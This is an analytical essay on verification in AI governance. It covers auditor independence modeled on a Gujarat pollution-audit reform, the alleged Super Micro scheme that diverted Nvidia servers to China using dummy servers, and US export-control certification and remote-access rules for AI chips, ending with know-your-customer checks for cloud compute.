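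The last row of the table may matter most, because pollution in Gujarat fell at the plants with most to fear from the regulator, and the accord has no regulator. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. An honest and damaging report would go to the company's own directors, who might well act on it but are also responsible for the company's profits.

Some auditors want rules for their own trade. A working auditor warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that auditors who do the job properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't. Such undercutting seems to have happened in Gujarat, where the going rate did not pay for the laboratory tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because Schellman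 sells this kind of assessment. An evaluator that earned equal fees from all six companies would risk a sixth of its income by offending one of them, compared with a fifteenth for a Gujarat audit team with 15 plants.

### Could the Gujarat reform work for AI?

The companies could pay into a common fund, which an outside body could use to assign auditors and to have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the auditors' tests. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could in principle assign the auditors.

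The board would probably have to assign auditors for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in trades where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and an AI developer's systems surely take longer to learn than a textile factory's chimney. The board would also have to decide who was eligible, which could be contentious because a company that can't choose its auditor will care a great deal about who is on the list. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has taken a strong interest in AI risk.

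Repeating the measurements would be harder still. The college staff in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large difference between their readings pointed to a false report. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model is aligned, one of them may be lenient, or they may have used different tests. That would make it hard to pay a bonus for accuracy.

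The size of a training run is more like a pollution reading, because an auditor can compare it with a numerical limit. If a rule applied above 10²⁶ FLOP and auditors reported many runs at 9 × 10²⁵, a regulator would have good reason to order repeat checks. But the college staff in Gujarat could take a fresh sample from a chimney that was still smoking, whereas a second auditor of a finished training run has to work from records that the company under audit may have written.

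## The Super Micro case: audited records for servers that were not there

Servers should be easier to audit than a finished training run, because an auditor can walk into a warehouse and count them. In August 2025 the compliance team of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, checked on a customer in Southeast Asia and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. US prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

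The allegations come from an indictment of three men, made public on 19 March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists the four counts, which include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the US, defraud the country and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and reports that Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

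Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has not appeared in court. The claims below about Liaw and Chang are therefore allegations, some of which a trial may contradict.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. They refer to it only as a "U.S. Manufacturer", but the company identified itself the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (Supermicro, 2026). It is still under investigation. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Super Micro has received a grand jury subpoena about the indictment and the company's compliance programme, as well as inquiries from the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export rules.

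### One buyer and $2.5 billion

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the prosecutors' case. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers whose customers in China wanted servers containing advanced Nvidia chips. Sending them to China requires a US licence, which neither the defendants nor Super Micro had. The two men allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order the servers as if for the firm itself.

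Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the US and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In its summary, the Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no figure for any other period, referring only to "massive quantities", so the alleged diversion is at least a fifth of the sales and could be nearly all of them. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

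Even a fifth would be a lot of computing. If a server with eight chips as powerful as the H100 costs $300,000, then $510 million buys 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips. Running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, as in the Jakarta example, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a year and a half. With 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed, it would take about three years.

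### The end user on paper

The purchase documents seem to have been mostly accurate. Company-1 did order the servers, and the payments passed through New York banks, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. An accountant who matched Super Micro's invoices with those payments would probably have found nothing wrong. But an invoice only shows who bought a server, and a company can order and pay for servers on someone else's behalf.

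Super Micro therefore also needed evidence of who would use the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the sales. If so, two of Super Micro's managers helped a customer deceive their employer.

This is a problem for any warranty chain, which depends on each firm treating its customer's affirmation with some suspicion. In the diamond example each firm was a single signer, but a large company contains people with different interests. The sales staff benefit when a shipment leaves, while the compliance staff get the blame if it turns up in the wrong country. A seller's affirmation is poor evidence if the people who want the sale can supply the documents that the compliance staff rely on.

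It also makes a safe harbour for good faith, like the one for oil insurers, hard to apply to compute, because the rule would have to define whose knowledge counts as the firm's. Super Micro's compliance team may well have acted in good faith, while Liaw, who sat on the board, allegedly knew the truth. The company's chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that these men deceived the company too. Gerut reports that an investigation led by the board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but that finding doesn't cover Liaw, who had resigned by then.

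### Holds on shipments and a "friendly" auditor

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became concerned, put holds on shipments and started audits. Rybicki, an outside expert, told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. That seems right, but holding shipments is more than any diamond trade body is known to have done about a false warranty.

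Liaw and Chang then allegedly took steps to have the holds lifted. According to prosecutors, Chang also worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during the audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

The leases would have shown where the servers could run. If each of 2,107 servers draws 10 kilowatts, together they need about 21 megawatts, plus cooling, and few companies have a building that can supply that. An auditor could have asked the landlord to confirm the leases, but that check fails if the landlord is part of the scheme.

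Factories in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor too, until the experiment removed that choice. But Super Micro was also auditing its own customer, so it would have lost the sales after a bad result, whoever the auditor was.

The company's structure may have made matters worse. According to Gerut, David Weigand was both chief financial officer and chief compliance officer when a 2024 board investigation found lapses in the company's procedures. He was therefore responsible for both the accounts and the department that could hold up sales. The company committed to start looking for a new chief financial officer "immediately" and appointed one nearly two years later, in October 2026.

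### What the auditors counted

Prosecutors say the defendants staged dummy servers for the August 2025 audit at a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. They allegedly used thousands of these non-working replicas of Super Micro's products over the course of the scheme. A diamond dealer in Antwerp could do the same by filling the safe with glass of the right weight, and the books would balance until somebody tested a stone.

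Servers have serial numbers, which should make them easier to track than diamonds. But if the number is on a sticker, someone can move it to another machine, so an auditor who reads only the stickers in a warehouse can't be sure the original servers are there.

The replicas could not run, so switching on a few machines chosen at random would probably have exposed them. If Company-1 claimed to be using the servers, an auditor could also have asked the power company how much electricity the site consumed, a record that neither the buyer nor the seller writes. Fuel audits apply the same idea when they compare a plant's biodiesel with the vegetable oil it bought. Servers in storage use no electricity, but at $300,000 each, 2,107 of them would cost about $630 million, and an auditor might reasonably ask why a customer was not using them.

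The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes a much simpler alleged failure at a separate inspection. One of the company's auditors should have been on site, but prosecutors say he was elsewhere, enjoying himself at Company-1's expense. A second auditor repeating some of the checks, as the college staff did in Gujarat, might have quickly discovered his absence.

In a statement published by the broadcaster KEYT, Super Micro called the men's alleged conduct a "contravention of the Company's policies and compliance controls" and said it had a robust compliance programme. Both claims could be true. The company had a team that held shipments, ordered audits and counted servers. A programme like that can catch a careless customer, but it is much less useful against a senior vice president who knows how it works.

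### The government's own inspection

In December 2025 the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's servers itself. A recording from 18 December, the night before the inspection, allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, which they then packed in Super Micro's boxes. Some of these were dummies the company's auditors had seen in August. During the inspection, prosecutors say, Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

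So the defendants used the same deception on the state inspection as on the private audit, again in a warehouse that the buyer had rented. They also seem to have known when the officer was coming. An official who visits by appointment and looks at labels has little advantage over a company auditor who does the same. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes unannounced visits and cross-checks against factory logs, which would have made the staging harder.

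The government does have an advantage once a deception is discovered. A customer who deceives a supplier's auditor may lose the supplier, but Sun faces prison, and his plea includes conspiracies to defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He has also agreed to testify if asked, an agreement no private auditor could have obtained.

It is less clear whether the inspection itself worked. The U.S. Department of Justice describes the dummies as an "attempt to pass" it and does not say whether they fooled the officer. Federal agents arrested Liaw and Sun three months later.

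### How the deception came to light

The Justice Department's announcement credits the FBI and the Commerce Department with uncovering the scheme but does not explain what first made them suspicious. The evidence it describes includes two things that reconciling invoices would not have produced: surveillance footage from the warehouse, and encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide this from Super Micro's compliance team.

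If the December inspection was routine and the officer noticed something odd, state verification worked on the first attempt, and that would favour more inspections. If agents were already investigating Company-1 because of a tip, the inspection may have mattered mainly because it gave the defendants another chance to incriminate themselves. That would favour rewards and protection for employees who report their managers.

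In 2024 Hindenburg Research, a firm that profits when the companies it criticises lose value, had already accused Super Micro of violating export controls, among other things. Super Micro's outside auditor, EY, resigned soon afterwards because it could no longer vouch for management's financial statements. A special committee reviewed the matter and found no evidence of fraud, according to The Next Web. Gerut reports that the review covered export controls as well as accounting. Hindenburg's accusation may have concerned other sales, but Company-1 was already buying servers that year.

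### Other cases, other front companies

The Super Micro case is by far the largest of these prosecutions. EconoTimes compares it with four other US cases and finds that they share legitimate-looking buyers, routes through Southeast Asia and altered packaging. The five cases have 14 defendants in total. Some have pleaded guilty, and in one case a judge has excluded key evidence.

In Tampa, the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the people behind the purchases lied about where the chips were going and received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for them. Janford might have passed a credit check, since the money was real. Asking why a real estate company needed Nvidia's best chips would have been a better check.

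In the Houston case, prosecutors say workers at a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings from the goods and applied labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendant Hsu and the company Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China. The relabeling was meant to deceive whoever handled the boxes after the sale, so an honest end-user statement from an earlier buyer would not have prevented it.

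Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that two Chinese nationals arrested in California in August 2025 allegedly used a company there to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through Malaysia and Singapore. EconoTimes notes that in a Los Angeles case involving the same two destinations, the paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left because exports to those countries did not yet require a licence. Washington announced licence requirements for both in November 2026, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. In October 2026 prosecutors charged another Californian with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reports.

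In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought their own case, indicting nine people and alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. A partial diversion like this may be harder to spot than a complete one, because a buyer with 56 real servers left can switch them on for a visitor.

Nearly all of these cases involve a false statement about the destination or the user, so that part of the pattern looks general. Help from inside the server maker does not look general, because accounts of the other cases mostly concern front companies, brokers and exporters, and nobody in them is as senior at a manufacturer as Liaw was. Staged inspections may be more common than the charges suggest. Tom's Hardware, cited by The Next Web, reported an accusation that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then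 sent the chips onward.

None of this shows how often affirmations are false. Prosecutors can only charge the schemes they find, and they are more likely to find the clumsy ones. A buyer who signs a false end-user statement, keeps the real servers running in Malaysia for a year and only then sells them may never be charged.

### Nvidia's checks

Super Micro's sales also depended on Nvidia, which supplied the chips. The Justice Department did not criticize Nvidia's due diligence when it announced the case, and prosecutors have not charged Nvidia.

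Nvidia's best evidence that its checks work comes from another case, which prosecutors announced within two weeks of the Super Micro one. Three people allegedly tried to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. In January 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, one of them asked a company handling the order to add two colleagues to an email thread about a compliance review. The company handling the order replied that one of the colleagues worked for a China-based firm and that it was "odd" nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The following month, the California company that made the chips for 600 of the servers tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not.

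Nvidia told CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers, that its "due diligence process works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia said the would-be smugglers did not clear the process and received no chips from the company.

This reply is fair for Thailand, where a few people reading their email did what thousands of pages of invoices might not have done, but it is weaker for Super Micro. Nvidia's direct customer in that case was Super Micro itself, a well-known American server maker that presumably passed any check Nvidia ran on it. The alleged smugglers did not need to get chips from Nvidia because they could get servers from Super Micro with the chips already installed. To catch them, Nvidia would have had to check Super Micro's customer, using documents that Super Micro's own managers had allegedly helped to falsify.

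The two cases also suggest that an end-user check is worth having when the people doing it have no stake in believing the buyer. Both sets of buyers named a company in Southeast Asia, and both orders would have gone through if everyone had accepted the name. People with no such stake handled the Thai order, but at Super Micro, those who vouched for Company-1 allegedly included the people who had recruited it.

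The Next Web calls the whole arrangement an honour system because it relies almost entirely on what buyers declare and on the compliance of every intermediary after them. That is a little too harsh, since Super Micro's staff held shipments and the Commerce Department sent an officer. But both visits took place on the buyer's premises and depended on what the buyer chose to show.

Members of Congress have since taken an interest in Nvidia's business in China. EconoTimes reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance role that will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. The announcement came shortly before Huang was due to appear in the House and the Senate. Direct access to the board should make it harder for a sales manager to lift a hold on a suspicious order. It might not have helped at Super Micro, where Liaw sat on the board from December 2023.

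## US chip rules that rest on certifications

If the prosecutors are right about Super Micro, false end-user records were enough to get servers past a compliance team that was already suspicious. Two US rules from 2026 depend on similar records, but these go to officials, who can refuse the sale. The January rule lets some Nvidia chips into China, and the November rule restricts chips for data centres in other countries that rent computing to Chinese companies.

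### What an exporter must certify

Until January 2026, US officials presumed they would refuse a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, changed this to a case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily. It has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but more and faster memory.

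An exporter who wants the case-by-case review has to file a long certification that covers both the exporter's own business and people the exporter may never meet.

| What the exporter states | Who knows whether it is true | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's speed, memory and connections are as described | The exporter | A test by an independent laboratory |
| China and Macau get at most half the computing power that US customers have received from the same chip | The exporter | Sales data |
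| The sale delays no US orders and takes no factory capacity from US customers | The exporter and its manufacturers | Supporting data |
| No military, weapons or blacklisted user gets the chips, even remotely | The buyer | The exporter's confirmation |
| The buyer screens its remote users | The buyer | A description of its procedures |
| These are the remote users with links to China, Russia or six other places | The buyer | A list |
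| Cloud customers will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | The buyer's customers | The exporter's verification |
| The buyer's site is physically secure | The buyer | A description |

The bureau promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any methods it thinks appropriate, but it requires an outside tester only for the claim in the top row. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US, test there, own no stake in any party to the deal and pick its own sample from each batch. The exporter apparently chooses the laboratory, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, but a lenient laboratory would take a bigger risk than those auditors did, because anyone with the same chip can repeat the test and the bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

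The H200's speed hardly needs an independent check, because Nvidia publishes it and its American customers would notice if the figure were wrong. Laboratory testing might catch an exporter who secretly substitutes faster chips, which is useful, but it provides no information about the buyer.

The buyer has to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who controls it, to keep military and blacklisted users from getting remote access. If the buyer rents out computing, it must also limit who can use the chips to train or run models. The buyer describes these procedures to the exporter, who passes the description to the bureau, forming a short warranty chain.

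The broadest statement concerns cloud customers, who must not give a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to any user the licence application did not disclose, unless the bureau agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a customer from publishing a model for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do. The promise also covers models that nobody has trained yet. The exporter may verify it "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which could mean asking the buyer.

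The cap of one half suits an audit much better, because an auditor can compare Nvidia's sales records with invoices and customs entries. Even an outsider can roughly check what the cap implies. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. If Nvidia sent them all there under these licences and respected the cap, its American customers must have received at least 1.2 million.

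The bureau expected the change to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Such estimates are rough, but a proper check of one Chinese cloud company's customers would surely take longer.

### Approved buyers with empty offices

By November 2026 the US had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s, Times of AI reports. They included Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish version of the New York Times report by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), examines a much less familiar cleared firm, New Matrix, with an address in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing.

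New Matrix was 17 months old and had US approval to assemble H200s into servers. The reporters found a bare room with no lights at its listed address. The building's directory did not list the company, and the park's management had no record of it. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at the address of Maginfra, another approved company.

An empty office proves little by itself, because a firm can register in one place and work in another, and it is unlikely to assemble servers in an office. The ownership records are more troubling. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department added to its export blacklist, the Entity List, in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. Analysts also link Maginfra to Inspur,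 the blacklisted company that reportedly owns part of Aivres, the seller of the Jakarta racks. New Matrix did not respond to the reporters, and the US government has not found that either company broke a rule.

An exporter could have sold to New Matrix, and so supplied people the blacklist was meant to stop, without certifying anything false. The exporter has to confirm that no party to the deal is on the blacklist, and the reports do not say that New Matrix was on it. In September 2025 the bureau extended the blacklist to firms in which listed companies own at least half, but it suspended that extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and the approvals fell within that period. Even if the extension had been in force, owners who merely appear in the records of a listed firm's associates might have passed the ownership test.

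The bureau told the New York Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, had "a ton of concerns" that neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia was doing the necessary due diligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Nvidia replied that it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, but this, even if true, does not establish whether anyone had visited the address.

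Government officials did this verification, and they seem to have largely read documents. Reporters learned more by going to the edge of Beijing, even though the officials had powers that no private auditor has.

Few of the chips had arrived, because China was slow to let them in. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. H200s reached China in August under Chinese import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was thought to have a US licence for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

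### Why rented computing was exempt

A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the bureau concluded that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau took the same position in 2014. In its view, an export happened when hardware or software went abroad, and a customer who ran a job on a remote machine had not received the machine. This position was reasonable in 2009, when there was no ban on AI chips to get around.

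Since November 2023, US rules have required exporters to have a licence to supply chips to a company anywhere in the world if that company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In January 2025 the Biden administration made this requirement part of a new worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system's new requirements, and exporters asked whether the older one still applied. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. The guidance also allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

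None of this affected the Jakarta racks, which Indosat bought and INF Tech only rented.

### Twelve million TPP

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by regulating the chips and restricting what their owners may do with them, without calling the rental of computing an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury, whose sanctions office wrote the guidance on oil-price affirmations, wrote this rule with the National Security Council.

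"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 758 H100s. That many H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, perform about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. They would need 26 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The threshold is far below what the largest models require, which makes sense if the worry is that a customer will combine several batches of rented chips.

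Suppose a Shanghai company wants as much computing power as the Jakarta racks provide, and rents 5,600 H100s, 700 from each of eight operators in eight countries. Each data centre provides about 11 million TPP, so every operator can truthfully state that it is below the threshold.

The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with three halls in Malaysia therefore can't evade the threshold by splitting a customer's computing among them. But the eight operators in the example are unrelated, and only the customer knows about all eight contracts. The sites are probably not linked if the customer uses each for a separate job. If it connects them over the internet to train one model, they may count as linked, but the operators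 might never find out.

The counting rule also matters to an operator with many small Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies" based in the embargoed countries, while Wiley writes of "an entity". Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold if the operator has to add them together, but each would be far below it if counted separately. Both firms put the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies send the government comments on the threshold and on how to add up the TPP.

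### What the seller knows and what the operator knows

The requirement for data centres depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the sale. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a firm deliberately avoids the facts, so a server maker can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are. But if it asks, gets a plausible answer and has no reason to doubt it, the requirement does not seem to apply, even if the answer was a lie. In practice, this gives an honest seller protection similar to the oil insurers' safe harbour.

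The government also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on anyone in the embargoed countries who indirectly owns or controls a customer. This could be hard, because a Singapore company that rents 1,000 chips may belong to a Caribbean holding company, which may itself belong to another. The data centre operator will usually start with a form that the customer filled in.

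The rule handles customers who arrive after the sale better than a chain of invoices would. Suppose a server maker sends 1,500 H100s to an operator in Poland whose customers are European banks. Nine months later, the operator agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, which brings the operator's Chinese business to 15.8 million TPP. The server maker has done nothing wrong, but the operator now needs a US licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale, because export law treats the new use as a transfer of the chips. A foreign manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building the chips into its own servers, because the rule applies however small the share of American content is.

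This puts the duty on the operator, which has the information but also the most to lose by admitting what it knows. At $2 per GPU-hour, the contract with Shanghai would bring in about $17.5 million a year.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, those without one "face future export restrictions". This gives operators a good reason to comply if they expect to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but those that already have all the chips they want may be less worried. If INF Tech still rents the whole Jakarta installation, that site provides it with 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold.

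Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, are exempt. The bureau does not consider them the same kind of threat to national security. But the exemption depends on how a customer uses the chips, which is the hardest thing to affirm. Suppose the company behind a Chinese shopping app rents 3,000 H100s in Thailand for its recommendations and has little use for them at night. If it trained a language model on them for eight hours every night, it could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, a twentieth of the total used to train Grok 4, under a contract that still described a shopping app.

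### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is and whatever the exporter knows. The bureau chose these countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips would be diverted from them, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Aivres would have to apply for a licence to sell the same racks to Indosat today, even if it had never heard of INF Tech.

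The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there, as long as whoever ships or transfers the chips files reports. When a large American cloud company builds in Malaysia, a seller's statement about who the recipient is replaces a government decision.

Reports published within a week of the rule suggest such statements need careful checking. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported on 25 November that at least two of Nvidia's California customers are Chinese-owned. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) names them as RiCloud AI and Aivres, and notes that the US government has not accused either of wrongdoing.

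RiCloud AI runs data centres from San Jose and is an Nvidia preferred partner, which gives it priority access to the best chips. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that public filings class Nvidia's sales to RiCloud AI as domestic, although its parent, Yuxing, is Chinese. ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that a second company changed its name after the US blacklisted its parent. Some of the chips were then sold or leased to companies in Southeast Asia, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) also reports.

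To see how the exemption would work for a company like these, suppose one with an office in San Jose and a parent in Beijing buys 1,000 H100s from a server maker in California. The chips have not left the country, so the sale is not an export and needs no licence. The company then has three options.

It could sell the chips to a Malaysian firm, but that now requires a licence because the recipient is not American. The November rule closes this route if the seller obeys it.

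The company could also ship the chips to its own data hall in Malaysia and lease the computing to a local firm. The recipient would then be a company headquartered in San Jose, which is exempt on a literal reading. It should still need a licence under the older requirement for companies with Chinese parents, but someone has to notice the parent. The company files the report because it ships the chips, and it has a reason to hide its Chinese parent. Officials could find the Chinese owners through corporate filings, as CBS did, but they would first have to decide to look into a company that had stated in its paperwork that it did not need a licence.

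Or the company could leave the chips in California and let Chinese customers use them remotely. The new requirement covers exports and transfers abroad, and these chips would not be exported, so these rules still seem to allow this.

Much also depends on what counts as "headquartered in the United States." A headquarters can be a few rooms with one employee, and the reports from Beijing suggest that it may not need any staff.

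### Approval before the sale

The US can also examine the recipient first. Under the validated end-user programme, officials assess a foreign company and, if satisfied, let suppliers ship to it without a licence for each shipment. The Commerce Department opened the programme to data centres in October 2024. An applicant had to disclose its owners, customers and security arrangements and agree to let US officials review the site.

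Such a review can concentrate on things that already exist, such as the building, the owners and the guards. It also happens before the chips are delivered, so an operator that refuses to show officials a lease or a customer list doesn't get them. An auditor who arrives after delivery has much less leverage. If the data centre expects 20 shipments over several years, one thorough review may also be less work for everyone than 20 licence applications.

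But an approval can become outdated as easily as a signed statement can. A data centre that serves hospitals when officials visit in March may serve a Shanghai AI company by June, and unless officials return, they depend on the operator to report the change. The approved H200 buyers also show that advance approval is only as reliable as the examination behind it.

The Biden administration wanted validated end users to be central to its worldwide licensing system. The written assurances described in its January 2025 guidance were meant for applications for validated end user status. The November rule formally removes most of that system.

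A chip factory that receives a design from a firm without US approval must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in certain countries. The factory may then have to turn the order down, whereas in a warranty chain the designer could settle the matter by signing a statement.

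### Objections and inspectors

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule as an important step towards closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, so most of the industry's formal objections have yet to appear, though companies' lawyers have already identified several.

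Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". Operators who rented computing to Chinese customers could point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and they have a fair complaint if officials now treat those deals as suspect. The firm also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which means losing some of the efficiency of sharing machines. The deadline for existing services comes 29 days after the comment period closes, so an operator may have to apply for a licence under a threshold that the bureau is still reconsidering.

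Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also raises doubts about the choice of countries and whether the government has enough staff to enforce the rule. Listing only five countries gives smugglers a reason to go through others. The bureau threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against governments that tolerate evasion, a kind of pressure that no trade association can apply. It is hard to say whether Washington would use these measures against a friendly country over a few thousand chips.

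The bureau told the New York Times that it imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. If 30 of the new officers worked only on data centre visits, in pairs, and each pair finished one site every two weeks, they would make about 390 visits a year. There are only two dozen approved Chinese buyers, so access may be a bigger problem than the number of officers. US officials can inspect a company in China only if Beijing cooperates, and in other countries they need at least the host government's consent.

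They also have to know which operators to visit. Under the November rule, an operator that serves large Chinese customers is supposed to identify itself by applying for a licence. If it doesn't apply, it looks the same in the bureau's files as an operator with no Chinese customers.

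## What a cloud provider can check about a customer's training run

To obey the November rule, a data-centre operator has to find out where its customers are headquartered and how much computing they use. Researchers proposed similar checks years earlier, mainly so that governments would know who was training the most powerful AI models. A provider can check some of this information against its own records, but for some of it the provider has to rely on what the customer says.

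### Checks for the biggest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do, on anyone renting enough compute to train a leading model. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. At that level the checks would have covered only a handful of models, though they expected the number to grow.

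A provider can use its billing records to keep a running total of each customer's compute. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because a customer that needs thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales team first.

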